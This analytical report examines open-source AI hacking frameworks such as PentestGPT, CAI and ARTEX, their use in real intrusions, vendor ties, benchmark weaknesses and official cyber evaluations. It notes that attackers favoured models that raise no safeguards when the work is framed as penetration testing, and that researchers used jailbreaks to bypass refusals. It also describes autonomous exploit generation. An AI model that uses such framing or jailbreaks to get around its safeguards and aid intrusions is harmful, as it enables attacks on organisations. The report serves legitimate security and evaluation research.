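ARTEX can be cheap to run. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) reports AI fees of up to $1,500 for some campaigns. Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models and then using those keys to run further thefts, so some attackers may have paid even less.

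Most attackers used models weaker than the strongest available. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) reports that the FBI examined attacker-controlled ARTEX systems and found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common. The FBI says attackers use these models because they are capable enough, relatively cheap and show no visible safeguards when a user presents the work as penetration testing.

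### CyberStrikeAI

Two security companies have described attacks with CyberStrikeAI. Kaspersky investigated a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Zorz reports that the attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day, did nothing for two weeks and then installed the agent. Reaching the accounts that control the whole network took another three to four days.

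This case is evidence of skill at post-exploitation, but not that CyberStrikeAI could have gained initial access on its own. Kaspersky didn't link the campaign to a known group, though several clues suggested a Chinese-speaking operator.

Microsoft's case, described in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), was a much faster attack on an internet provider. According to Decipher, the attackers were querying subscriber records within seven minutes of the first command Microsoft recovered, and had reached three more servers within 13 minutes. When one connection failed, the attackers found another route within minutes. Defenders contained the attack after a few hours.

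The seven minutes exclude any preparation before the first recorded command. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) also notes that Microsoft does not call the attack fully autonomous. Microsoft saw similar behaviour in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator and two universities. That is weaker evidence than Microsoft had for the attack on the internet provider, which it tied to the attackers' own copy of CyberStrikeAI.

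### PentAGI, Cairn and weaker evidence

Google's reports cover more tools but give less public detail about each one. In September 2026, Google's threat intelligence group described the more advanced attackers as only starting to move from simple prompts to agents. By 30 October, the group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, were advising companies on how to defend against such agents. Their advice, in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), followed recent intrusions with ARTEX and similar frameworks.

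A second report, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), followed on 16 November. According to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Google linked open-source frameworks including PentAGI and Cairn to activity against a US aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. Otto doesn't say how many cases there were, when the activity began or how Google identified the tools. He describes the organisations as targets, so the attackers may not have got in. The evidence that attackers have used PentAGI is good, but the evidence that it worked for them is much thinner than for ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI.

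Counts of exposed servers are even weaker evidence of use by attackers. Cisco Talos found more than 700 copies of PentAGI that anyone could reach over the internet, and the security company Censys found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control pages. Some of these probably belong to attackers, but authorised testers, students and researchers can also leave a server exposed. The counts also miss copies on private networks, so the number used maliciously could be higher or lower. Cisco Talos also names HexStrike AI as an example of this kind of software, but that doesn't show that attackers used it.

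Publicity about ARTEX also encouraged speculation. The FBI published its alert during a series of outages at Microsoft, US banks and the Federal Aviation Administration. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that ARTEX had caused any of them.

### The "fully automated" attack

Google's November report also described what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack with no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion. They call the system that carried it out "exploit_agent". When a software company releases a security update, the system works out which flaw the update fixes, then writes and runs an attack on that flaw. Files on the attackers' server suggested they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

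Otto does not name any open-source penetration testing tool behind exploit_agent, and he treats PentAGI and Cairn as separate activity, so it would be a mistake to credit this attack to the community tools. People still had to build the system before the attack began. Its configuration file contained a note in Russian about where the user should enter the keys for the AI models.

In February 2026, PentestGPT v2's developers were cautious about how well their results would carry over to real tests. Google's report nine months later doesn't contradict their caution, because exploit_agent had an easier job than a penetration tester. A tester has to examine one client's systems thoroughly and stay within the agreed scope. An attacker who doesn't need to breach any particular website can try the same flaw on thousands of them and ignore the failures. Attackers could fully automate that narrower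 job years before a machine can replace a good tester.

### What the attacks show about capability

Unlike the benchmarks, these cases involved working organisations, where nobody had planted a flaw for the agent to find and no published walkthrough existed. Some of the victims also had people and software trying to stop the attack.

They also suggest that a tool can be useful to attackers without doing especially well on benchmarks. CyberStrikeAI captured no flags on the hard exercises in the comparison by Peng and colleagues, yet attackers used it in real intrusions later the same year. They may have used a better model, but many real networks also have easier weaknesses than a hard exercise does, such as old passwords and forgotten servers. A merely competent agent can do well against these by trying everything. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against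 US Government* (2026) describes AI agents quickly combining several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control.

A success rate is much harder to get from these cases. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of Vapor Panda's more than 200 targets, which is less than 5%. Yet Trent cites press comments that about 70% of the targets showed signs of intrusion, either confirmed or judged with moderate confidence. That would be at least 140 organisations. The first figure probably leaves out some real break-ins, and the second includes cases that CrowdStrike couldn't confirm. Even an exact figure would measure the operator, the model and ARTEX together.

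Most failed attacks are never reported. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the release of fixes for two flaws in PHP, a widely used web programming language. Google found that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. Attackers therefore seem to have the same problem with false findings as authorised testers, but it matters less to them because they can discard the exploits that don't work.

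The known cases also over-represent careless attackers. Greig reports that ARTEX makes so many attempts that it sets off security alarms, although it works too fast for many defenders to keep up. CrowdStrike learned much of what it knows about Vapor Panda from files and transcripts that the group's controller sometimes exposed. ARTEX can also leave its name in the traces of an attack, and the FBI suggests using the name to tell it apart from other AI tools. An attacker who changed the name and slowed the agents down would be harder to spot, and investigators might not attribute the attack to ARTEX or even to AI.

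This makes it risky to conclude that AI agents are always noisy, since the noisy ones are the easiest to catch. It also means the first public report of an ability may come well after attackers first had it.

If attackers mostly ran ARTEX on inexpensive DeepSeek models, that is another reason to treat their results as closer to a minimum than a maximum for AI hacking ability in late 2026. But human help can make an agent look more capable than it is, for example when an operator supplies working keys or picks the next target. None of the investigators tested the same attack without the operator or without the tool.

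### The dispute over open release

On 8 October, Autumn-27 published a statement on GitHub denying any connection with the attacks. According to *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026), the developer called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent", promised to make ARTEX closed-source and stopped updating the public version. The repository was taken down the same month.

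By then it was too late to withdraw the tool. The FBI's November alert lists modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. In late November, several people were still distributing copies on GitHub despite requests to remove them. The title of Cox (2026), *I’m not going to remove the repository*, quotes someone who refused, apparently one of those distributors.

The developers of CAI and hackingBuddyGPT have defended their work as a way to help smaller organisations and ease the shortage of testers. The FBI recommends that organisations use automated testing to find dangerous routes through their networks before automated attackers do, which gives this argument some support. But it doesn't say that the testing tools should be open source, and a company could buy a commercial one.

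Critics focus on how easily attackers can get the software. Cisco Talos concludes that releasing ARTEX as open source, and the copies that followed, "almost certainly facilitated adoption" by different groups. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with little technical expertise carry out complex attacks on several targets at once. If so, open release helps skilled attackers work faster and also lets less skilled people become attackers.

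The public cases support the first of those effects better than the second. Vapor Panda had been active since 2021, and its operator clearly knew what to ask for. Amazon found that ARTEX let smaller groups run more campaigns at once than before, but small groups can be skilled. Stronger evidence for the second effect would be a series of successful attacks by people who had failed without the tool.

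Defenders of open release can also argue that determined attackers will build their own tools. Google's report contains two examples, exploit_agent and an automated attack framework that a group linked to China was developing. Plain coding agents also match many specialised tools on benchmarks, so removing every community project from GitHub would leave much of the capability in place. The argument is strongest for state-backed groups, which can pay programmers, and weaker for criminals who would never have built a planner, a shared memory and a set of tool connections themselves but can download them.

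The benefits are also harder to count than the harm. A break-in may lead to an FBI alert, but a company that uses one of these tools to find and fix a flaw has little reason to announce it. The attacks recorded since August 2026 are good evidence that open release does harm, but they don't establish whether that harm exceeds the benefits or how many of the attacks would have happened anyway.

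## How independent were the tools of AI companies and security vendors?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built none of the main open-source tools and appear to have paid for very little of the work, but most of the headline scores came from tools running their models. Security vendors were more closely involved. Several sell a paid version of their free tool, and one, XBOW, made the benchmark that most later projects use.

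Each result in the table depended on a company for at least one of five things: the tool, its funding, the backbone model, the test and the scoring.

| Result | Builder and known funders | Backbone model | Who made the test | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, 2024 benchmark | Mostly academics; Singapore government | OpenAI | PentestGPT's developers, from public practice machines | PentestGPT's developers |
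| CAI, "AI vs Human" contest | Alias Robotics; European Union | Anthropic | Palisade Research | Contest organisers |
| Shannon, XBOW benchmark | Keygraph | Probably Anthropic | XBOW, with changes by Keygraph | Keygraph |
| 13 frameworks, April 2026 | Various | DeepSeek | XBOW | Peng and colleagues |

### Builders and funding

hackingBuddyGPT, a university project, had few ties to security vendors but accepted help from large technology companies. In 2024 it was one of 11 projects in the GitHub Accelerator, a support programme for open-source AI. GitHub (2024) offered each project $40,000 in sponsorship, up to $350,000 in benefits from Microsoft and other companies, and access to credits from OpenAI. TU Wien Informatics notes that Microsoft owns GitHub. Most of the support was in kind, including credits for running AI models on Microsoft's cloud. That made some companies' models cheaper for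 the team to use, but there is no sign that it affected the team's findings.

PentestGPT had public funding. Deng and colleagues thank Singapore's National Research Foundation and its Cyber Security Agency for supporting the research, and list AWS, Huawei and TikTok as industry partners. The team's clearest link to a security vendor was its overlap with CAI's team, since Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics, Martin Pinzger and Stefan Rass co-wrote both the PentestGPT and CAI papers. In 2023 the three also wrote a paper with Deng and Liu on ExploitFlow, another hacking research project. The CAI paper's praise of PentestGPT as "a disruptive contribution" therefore comes partly from three of PentestGPT's own authors.

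CAI is made by Alias Robotics, a company with substantial public funding. The European Innovation Council lists an EU grant of €2,499,875 to the company, covering 70% of the funded project's budget. CORDIS, the EU's database of research grants, lists the company's main product as the Robot Immune System, which protects industrial robots from attack, but the company credits the grant with speeding up CAI's development. Alias Robotics also announced plans to raise €5 million in investment, half of it from the European Investment Bank.

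Public money made Alias Robotics less dependent on the large AI companies, but the company was still not neutral. Its grant came from a programme that helps businesses bring products to market, and the CAI paper argues that Europe needs its own cybersecurity AI.

### Commercial interests

A free tool can also advertise a paid one. Keygraph calls Shannon its "open source core" and sells a platform that runs an enhanced version. In *CAI PRO*, Alias Robotics offers its professional edition for €350 a month and says the free edition is about six months behind. Only paying customers get alias1, the security model that CAI mainly used in the Dragos contest, so outsiders have to pay to test CAI's public code with that model.

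The company also uses its research in its advertising. The CAI PRO page cites the claim that CAI is up to 3,600 times faster than humans, a figure that comes from a single exercise. It also cites the company's own benchmark as evidence that alias1 outperforms general-purpose models. But in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), alias1 solved 31% of 35 exercises from Cybench, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46%. alias1 may have done better on other parts of the benchmark. The researchers deserve credit for publishing a result that favoured a competitor, but the sales page doesn't mention it.

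Alias Robotics also plotted Cybench results over time, with its own models highlighted, in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026). Each model had three attempts at an exercise and up to 300 exchanges per attempt, while the CAIBench tests allowed one attempt and 100 exchanges. If the two sets of scores were combined, some of the effect of the looser limits would look like progress.

Commercial motives also affect what vendors say about AI companies. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accuse OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral of playing down their models' hacking ability, and they recommend CAI as a ready-made way to test it properly. They treat OpenAI's statement that its results are probably lower bounds as evidence of deliberate underreporting, but it could just as easily be an ordinary scientific caveat. Their complaint about weak harnesses is reasonable, but they haven't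 shown that the companies chose weak harnesses on purpose.

XBOW has a similar commercial interest, because customers have more reason to buy its platform if it greatly improves a model's performance. OpenAI's first assessment of GPT-5 found modest hacking ability, but de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported that the model had doubled the performance of XBOW's agent. Their finding is independent of OpenAI's assessment, but it is also an advertisement for XBOW's platform.

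### Whose model, and on what terms?

Even developers with no ties to an AI company usually pay one for access to its model. Patel and Almaiah (2026) write in *PentestChain* that almost all recent tools assume unrestricted access to a leading commercial model. They cite a survey in which only about a quarter of published prototypes included any test of a small or locally run model.

An AI company can therefore affect a tool's score without changing the tool, by training the model to refuse requests, blocking accounts or limiting who may use the model. OpenAI's models sometimes refused to produce hacking content for the first version of PentestGPT, so Deng and colleagues used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The 2024 scores so reflect models with some restrictions bypassed. If OpenAI had later blocked those prompts, PentestGPT could have scored lower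 with an equally capable model.

More recent tests had the same problem. MAPTA found nothing on the university network because GPT-5 refused the task, and Lovelace and colleagues could complete all their PentestGPT runs only after getting approved access. Without it, the newer version of PentestGPT would have looked weaker for reasons unrelated to its hacking ability.

When a company restricts a model's release, most developers can't test it at all. XBOW (2026) reported in April that it had belonged to a "select group" with early access to GPT-5.5, and that only a few people had seen Anthropic's Mythos model. MindStudio's company blog reports that OpenAI offered a version called GPT-5.5 Cyber to a list of "critical defenders" first. The personal blog monkfrom.earth describes OpenAI's Trusted Access programme and Anthropic's Project Glasswing as efforts to help defenders prepare for more capable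 models.

Under such rules, developers of community tools can test only the best models they can get, which may be well behind the best that exist. Vendors with early access can test stronger models, but they have a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier. XBOW called GPT-5.5 a "step change" in finding vulnerabilities when few outsiders could check the claim.

Open-weight models remove some of this dependence. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't withdraw it, change it or block their accounts, so researchers can repeat a test years later with the same model. The model may still refuse some requests, because refusals learned in training come with the download. A company also chose the training data, so contamination is just as possible.

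Tools that depend less on AI companies are usually less capable. The best model that CAI's developers classed as open-weight, Qwen2.5 72B, solved about half as many exercises as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. PentestChain gets around this by giving the model less to do. It chooses most attacks from a fixed table of 41 entries, which match known services to ready-made exploits, and uses the model mainly to label and rank information. It first tries a small Qwen model running on the user's own computer, and Patel and Almaiah report no spending on paid models. PentestChain is therefore much less dependent on AI companies, but its results are poor evidence of what AI models can do.

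### Whose test?

Waisman says that XBOW hired several penetration testing firms to design the exercises in its benchmark and gave them a list of vulnerability types to cover. This made it harder for XBOW to tailor the exercises to its own product. But XBOW still chose the vulnerability types, and it announced its own score of 85% when it released the exercises to everyone else.

Such scores have commercial value. *Partnering with XBOW*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, praises the company for solving 75% of web security benchmarks without human help. Other projects then had good reason to publish a score on the same scale. pwnkit lists XBOW alongside Shannon, MAPTA, BoxPwnr, KinoSec (92.3%), Cyber-AutoAgent (84.6%) and deadend-cli (77.6%, on about 98 exercises). The projects reported all these scores themselves.

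If the benchmark overrepresents flaws that language models find easily, every score on that list is too high as a measure of general web-hacking ability, and agreement between the projects' results doesn't correct the error. 0sec objects to treating the benchmark as a single common standard because teams have repaired its broken exercises separately, but the repaired copies are still not independent tests.

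Some teams made their own tests instead. PentestGPT's developers assembled the 182 sub-tasks, and hackingBuddyGPT's research group, Interactive Programming & Analysis at TU Wien, publishes a benchmark for gaining administrator rights on Linux machines. These teams don't rely on a vendor's choices, but they design the tool and also decide what counts as success.

Even when scoring is based on captured flags, developers choose which exercises to include and how many attempts to allow. Outside contests are more independent because the organisers set the exercises and rules for everyone.

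### Why ten tools are not ten measurements

Suppose ten teams build ten different tools, run them all on the same model and test them on the same 100 exercises. The model can solve 70 of the exercises itself, and the solutions to another 10 were in its training data. Each tool scores about 80. All ten scores are too high for the same reason, so their agreement is not strong confirmation, and adding an eleventh tool would not correct the error.

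In statistical terms, each score has a shared error, which comes from the model and the test, and an error of its own, which comes from the harness and from luck. Averaging the scores of *n* tools reduces only the second:

typical error of the average = √(shared² + own² / n)

If the shared error is typically 10 points and each tool's own error is typically 5, one score will be off by about 11.2 points and the average of ten scores by about 10.1. If all the errors were independent, the average would be off by about 3.5. In this example, the ten tools give about as much information as 1.2 independent measurements.

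The numbers are made up, and the comparison by Peng and colleagues showed that real harnesses differ much more. The harnesses' errors also don't fully cancel out, because a bad harness can hide a model's ability but a good one can't exaggerate it much. The best score is therefore usually a better guide to a model's ability than the average, although choosing the highest of many scores also favours lucky runs.

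Using one model and one test is the right way to find out which harness is best, because the shared errors affect all the tools in roughly the same way and mostly cancel out. Peng and colleagues used the same model and test throughout for this reason, so their study is strong evidence about harnesses but much weaker evidence about AI hacking ability in general.

### What outsiders can check

The strongest reason to trust these tools despite the shared interests is that outsiders can check many of the claims. Outside researchers have rerun several of the tools and often got lower scores. They didn't need the developers' permission, as they usually would with a commercial product.

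Some researchers have made their work easier to check. Dhakal and colleagues published their prompts, their repairs to the XBOW benchmark and a table of all 1,456 attempts behind their results. They withheld most of the full logs to avoid distributing exploit code. Anyone can recalculate their averages, but checking how an agent solved a particular exercise is harder.

Peng and colleagues released their testing framework and logs. Two of the co-authors work at Nanyang Technological University, where PentestGPT began, yet a modified PentestGPT finished last in their comparison. The experiments used more than 10 billion tokens and cost over $2,500 in model fees, and reading the logs took months. Few users of a free tool will test it this thoroughly, so most claims rely on a small number of people choosing to check them.

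A rerun with the same model and exercises can confirm that a developer reported a score accurately, but any contamination or bias in the test will affect the rerun too. Results on new targets provide more evidence. The organisers of the Hack The Box season and the Dragos contest set their own challenges, and the university network wasn't built as a test. However, the best-known AI entrants in those trials mostly ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. CAI's entry in the Dragos contest was an exception, but its main model was Alias Robotics' own.

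## Did they show the rise in capability before official evaluations did?

The tools only partly showed the rise in capability before official evaluations (tests that an AI company or a government institute ran or commissioned) did. The first open-source tools were public about a year before the UK government published its first tests of AI hacking ability, and PentestGPT gave early evidence that a harness could greatly improve a model's performance. But OpenAI had already published an assessment of GPT-4's hacking skills by then, and from late 2025 official evaluations showed more clearly how fast ability was rising. There is very little evidence that officials or AI companies used the tools' results.

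### 2023 and 2024

The exact order of events in early 2023 is uncertain. Ecosyste.ms dates PentestGPT's repository to about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, but the code may not have been public yet. Both PentestGPT and hackingBuddyGPT were available by the end of April.

At that point the tools were available, but their developers had published no measurements of how well they performed. On 29 May, KitPloit, a website that lists hacking tools, described Deng and colleagues' project as able to solve Hack The Box machines and CTF challenges. Readers had to take that claim on trust until Deng and colleagues first posted their paper in August. The hackingBuddyGPT team presented preliminary results in September, according to Ecosyste.ms.

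OpenAI had published its own findings in March in the *GPT-4 system card*, a document describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Outside security experts hired by the company found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code fitted in its context window, but was poor at building exploits for them. OpenAI concluded that the model was no better than existing tools at reconnaissance, exploitation or moving through a network. It attributed this to GPT-4's limited context window and its tendency to make things up.

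Deng and colleagues found the same two weaknesses, but also that a harness could partly make up for them. GPT-4 completed 138 sub-tasks with PentestGPT's task tree and 87 without it. Someone who had read only the system card might have thought GPT-4 was of little use to a penetration tester, but the paper showed that it could get into most easy practice machines if a skilled person typed the commands. Neither document gave any reason to expect full automation soon, and Deng and colleagues described it as "out of reach".

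The first tools came out before the launch of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) dates the launch to November 2023. AISI tested publicly available models in April 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and published the results on 20 May.

AISI (2024) gave five models 83 public CTF exercises for high-school students and 12 for university students. An exercise counted as solved if any of a model's three attempts succeeded. The best models solved more than half of the high-school exercises. On the university exercises, models could sometimes work out what a compiled program did, but they made no progress on the other types of problem. AISI also wrote ten private exercises that couldn't have been in the training data. The models did about as well on these, so memorised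 solutions probably don't explain the scores.

These results wouldn't have surprised anyone who had followed PentestGPT, which had solved 9 of 21 challenges in the picoMini contest, though none of those worth the most points. The tools were almost 13 months ahead of AISI going by release dates, or nine months going by the PentestGPT paper. AISI's evidence was stronger because its exercises were private, but it identified the models only by colours, such as Red and Purple, so outsiders couldn't tell which products had improved. The tools' developers usually named the models they used.

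In August 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University released the year's third measure, Cybench, a benchmark of 40 exercises from professional-level CTF contests. The best model solved 17.5% of them without hints, which left far more room to measure progress than the high-school exercises did.

The tools' results were confusing in 2024. PentestGPT completed 34% of tasks in tests by Isozaki and colleagues, compared with 76% in the original PentestGPT paper, but the tests were different. Comparing the two figures without allowing for this would have suggested that AI hacking ability was falling.

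### 2025

By the end of 2024, OpenAI was publishing CTF scores in its system cards. Its o1 card appears to give the earlier o1-preview model scores of 50% on high-school exercises, 25% on college ones and 16% on professional ones. The full o1 model did no better, and OpenAI thought this was largely because o1-preview followed instructions better. In January 2025, the *o3-mini system card* reported scores of 61%, 21% and 21% at the same three levels. These official results suggested little progress on the harder exercises, but they could be noisy too.

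CAI's results that spring looked much more dramatic. CAI solved 19 of 20 challenges in the "AI vs Human" contest, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the AI teams had a higher median score than the human teams. CAI also solved one challenge before any other entrant, four minutes ahead of a human team.

In April 2025, the month the CAI paper appeared, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* placed both models below the company's "High" risk threshold for cybersecurity. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, found that the models had improved but could not solve hard challenges. It concluded that they did not pose a significant risk as tools for cyberattacks.

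The two sets of results are compatible, and a reader needed both to understand the state of AI hacking in early 2025. The contest had no challenges above medium difficulty, and CAI's developers wrote in the same paper that fully autonomous systems "remain premature". They emphasised how well AI did on easy and medium problems, while OpenAI and Irregular emphasised its failures on hard ones.

Later that year, the tools' developers reported on new models quickly. David and Gervais published MAPTA's score of 77% on the XBOW benchmark in August, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. PentestGPT's developers released version 1.0 in December and reported a score of 86.5%, but didn't name the model they used.

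The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took longer to publish a trend. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of how models had changed since it began testing them in November 2023. The report found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* is dated 18 December 2025.

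By then, anyone following the open-source tools already knew that AI had become much better at short hacking exercises. But they had no consistent series of measurements, because the tools' developers kept changing the model, the harness and the test, while AISI could compare its own results over almost two years. Scores on Cybench had also risen. In separate tests on most of its exercises, an agent using GPT-5 solved 49% and one using Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46%.

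### 2026

In 2026 AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave an estimate of the speed of progress, which the tools had never provided. AISI estimates how long each hacking task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, a rate of about 2.8-fold growth per year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth per year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

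AISI made its February estimate of the faster pace internally and didn't publish it until May. It published its evaluation of Mythos Preview much sooner, on 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced the model. The main result, according to Ben's Bites' *Cybersecurity analysis*, was that the model solved 73% of expert-level CTF exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so most developers of open-source tools couldn't have measured its capability themselves.

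AISI also tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a range with a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. The ranges had no active defenders, and the models started with access to the network, so AISI did not test whether they could break in.

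The closest community result came slightly earlier, in February, when PentestGPT v2's developers reported that it had taken over four of the five computers in GOAD, another simulated company network. The tools were therefore not behind official testers in every respect, but nobody has run PentestGPT v2 on AISI's ranges, so it is unclear how the two results compare.

Dhakal and colleagues reported the community's best measurement of progress in July, two months after AISI's report. They found a 25-point rise in plain Codex's score on XBOW, a test that was nearly solved.

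The XBOW exercises also seem to require much less work than AISI's longest tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 used 103 million tokens over 208 attempts, or about half a million per attempt. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task and considers that limit low. Its longest task would take an expert about 12 hours.

AISI's tasks are also becoming too easy to measure further progress. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. AISI says that without the token limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. It also has human completion times for only a little over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. The exact doubling time is therefore uncertain, although the direction of progress is clear.

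Around the middle of the year, AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This was a useful warning, because attackers were soon running ARTEX on cheap DeepSeek models.

The table summarises what a reader could have learned from each kind of source.

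| Period | Community tools | Official evaluations | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–May 2023 | Two working tools, but no measurements | OpenAI: GPT-4 is poor at building exploits | – |
| August 2023 | Deng and colleagues: a harness greatly improves GPT-4's results, with a person typing the commands | – | – |
| 2024 | Isozaki and colleagues: PentestGPT completes 34% of tasks with GPT-4o | AISI: the best models solve over half of high-school exercises but few university ones | 17.5% |
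| January–April 2025 | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues: CAI solves 19 of 20 contest challenges | OpenAI: o3-mini solves 21% of professional exercises | – |
| August–December 2025 | Tools solve 77–87% of the XBOW benchmark | AISI: success on apprentice-level tasks has risen from just over 10% to 50% | 46–49% |
| February–July 2026 | Tools and plain agents solve 91–92% of the XBOW benchmark | AISI: time horizons double every 4.7 months or faster | – |

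### CAI's charge that companies understated their models' ability

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argued that the AI companies' tests often gave models a single turn, withheld tools or used simplified exercises, and that this "artificially" lowered the results to suit the companies' commercial interests.

Their main evidence was that OpenAI's o3-mini solved 14 of CAI's 23 selected exercises, although OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low. The details of the two tests don't support the accusation well.

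| | CAI's test of o3-mini | OpenAI's test of o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 23, from very easy to hard | More than 100, at high-school, college and professional level |
| Tools | Command line on Kali Linux, a system for security testers | Command-line tools on Kali Linux |
| Limit per attempt | 100 exchanges with the model | 60 rounds of tool use |
| Attempts | 1 | 12 |
| Result | 61% | 61% high-school, 21% college, 21% professional |

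OpenAI gave the model tools and let it work over multiple turns. CAI's limit on rounds was higher, but OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at each exercise instead of one. CAI's harness for this comparison was also very simple, so the comparison didn't show what an advanced harness could add.

In CAI's tests, o3-mini solved 14 of 23 exercises, or 61%, the same as OpenAI's figure for high-school exercises. The match is partly a coincidence, since the exercises and the number of attempts differed. But o3-mini solved none of CAI's hard exercises, which is consistent with OpenAI's finding that the model did well on simple problems and badly on difficult ones.

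OpenAI also left the high-school exercises out of its risk assessment. For the harder sets, it chose problems that required at least two exploitation steps and that a model couldn't solve by copying a textbook example. Its "low" rating meant o3-mini didn't do enough to advance real-world exploitation, not that it couldn't hack at all.

CAI's developers attribute OpenAI's caveat about lower bounds to the GPT-4 system card, but it is in the o3-mini card, directly after the CTF results. That placement suggests OpenAI was not trying to hide a possible underestimate.

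The case against Anthropic is weaker still. CAI's developers object to the company's description of Claude as improving at hacking but not yet a match for expert humans. That description fits CAI's own results reasonably well, since Claude was usually slower than the fastest human on Hack The Box machines. The developers' criticism of Mistral, that it had published no dedicated cybersecurity evaluation, is simpler and more convincing.

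CAI's developers were right, though, that official tests can miss a large part of a model's ability when the harness is weak or the budget is small, as XBOW's results with GPT-5 suggest. AISI acknowledges that its tests understate what current models can do because they use a token limit and a simple harness. It accepts this because using the same limit for every model makes the results comparable over time.

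Officials shared some of the other concerns in the CAI paper before it came out. Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (February 2025) that the institute was moving beyond public CTF exercises because they were too simple and unrealistic and rarely included defenders. CAI's developers also called for independent checks on companies' results. Irregular's work on o3 and o4-mini was a step toward this, although Irregular collaborated with OpenAI on it.

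The evidence therefore supports the claim that official scores were often too low, as OpenAI and AISI have both said, but not that companies lowered them on purpose.

### Did officials or AI companies use the tools' results?

No clear public evidence shows that PentestGPT's or CAI's results changed an official evaluation, a risk rating or a government policy. OpenAI doesn't mention either tool in the cybersecurity section of its o3-mini system card, and AISI doesn't mention them in its May 2024 account of its cyber tests or its May 2026 report on time horizons. Those are only three documents, and other system cards or the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, may cite the tools. A citation would show that the writers knew about the research, but not that a tool's score had affected their conclusions.

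The closest thing to direct influence came from other open research. For its harder CTF exercises in 2024, AISI used a harness based on work by Shao and colleagues, who had studied how well language models solved such exercises. The harness gave the models specialised software like that available to human players, and AISI used it to make its own measurements.

CAI's developers recommended that AI companies test their models with the tool, but no company is known to have done so. There is better evidence that an AI company influenced CAI, since the developers say they based the tool's original agent design on OpenAI's Swarm library.

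Although PentestGPT lacked official influence, it was popular on GitHub within a year, and researchers used it as a standard point of comparison. Its audience was mainly people who already worked on security or AI agents, and they could learn from it in 2023 even if governments didn't.

AISI's results reached a different audience from the open-source tools. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports reactions to a government message to business leaders. Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security company Huntress called it "an alarm bell" and pointed to AISI's estimate that hacking ability was doubling every four months. Companies are more likely to act on a government institute's warning than on a score in a GitHub repository, even if the score came first.

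The FBI did warn the public about ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing tool, in November 2026, but only because attackers were using it. Officials saw it as a threat rather than a measure of what AI could do.

### Early signal or echo?

The best argument that the tools were an early signal comes from 2023, when PentestGPT's developers showed that a model's weak performance in an ordinary chat was a poor guide to what it could do with a plan and a memory. They did this nine months before AISI published any results and released the code so that others could check it.

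OpenAI was at least partly aware of this possibility. The GPT-4 system card describes how the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. But the center was testing whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI doesn't describe a similar test of penetration testing, so PentestGPT still added new information.

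The tools' results could also be useful when they came out after a model's release. CAI's developers published their paper less than two months after the date of the Claude version they used, and the gap was even shorter for MAPTA's results with GPT-5. Both papers appeared months before AISI's first trend report. Anyone who read them critically would have had good reason to expect official scores to rise.

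These reports were hard to assess, however. The CAI paper's abstract put its strong contest result next to the misleading figure of 3,600 times human speed. Such exaggerated claims could lead readers to greatly overestimate AI hacking capability, even if they correctly concluded that it was rising, or to dismiss the whole paper and miss the contest result.

The argument that the tools' results only followed model releases is strongest from 2025 onwards. Scores rose mainly when tool developers switched to better models, as the experiments with plain Codex confirm. These developers usually have to wait for a model's release, while AISI and some of the companies' partners can test it beforehand. Tool developers could therefore publish results faster than an institute, but they could rarely be the first to discover what a new model could do.

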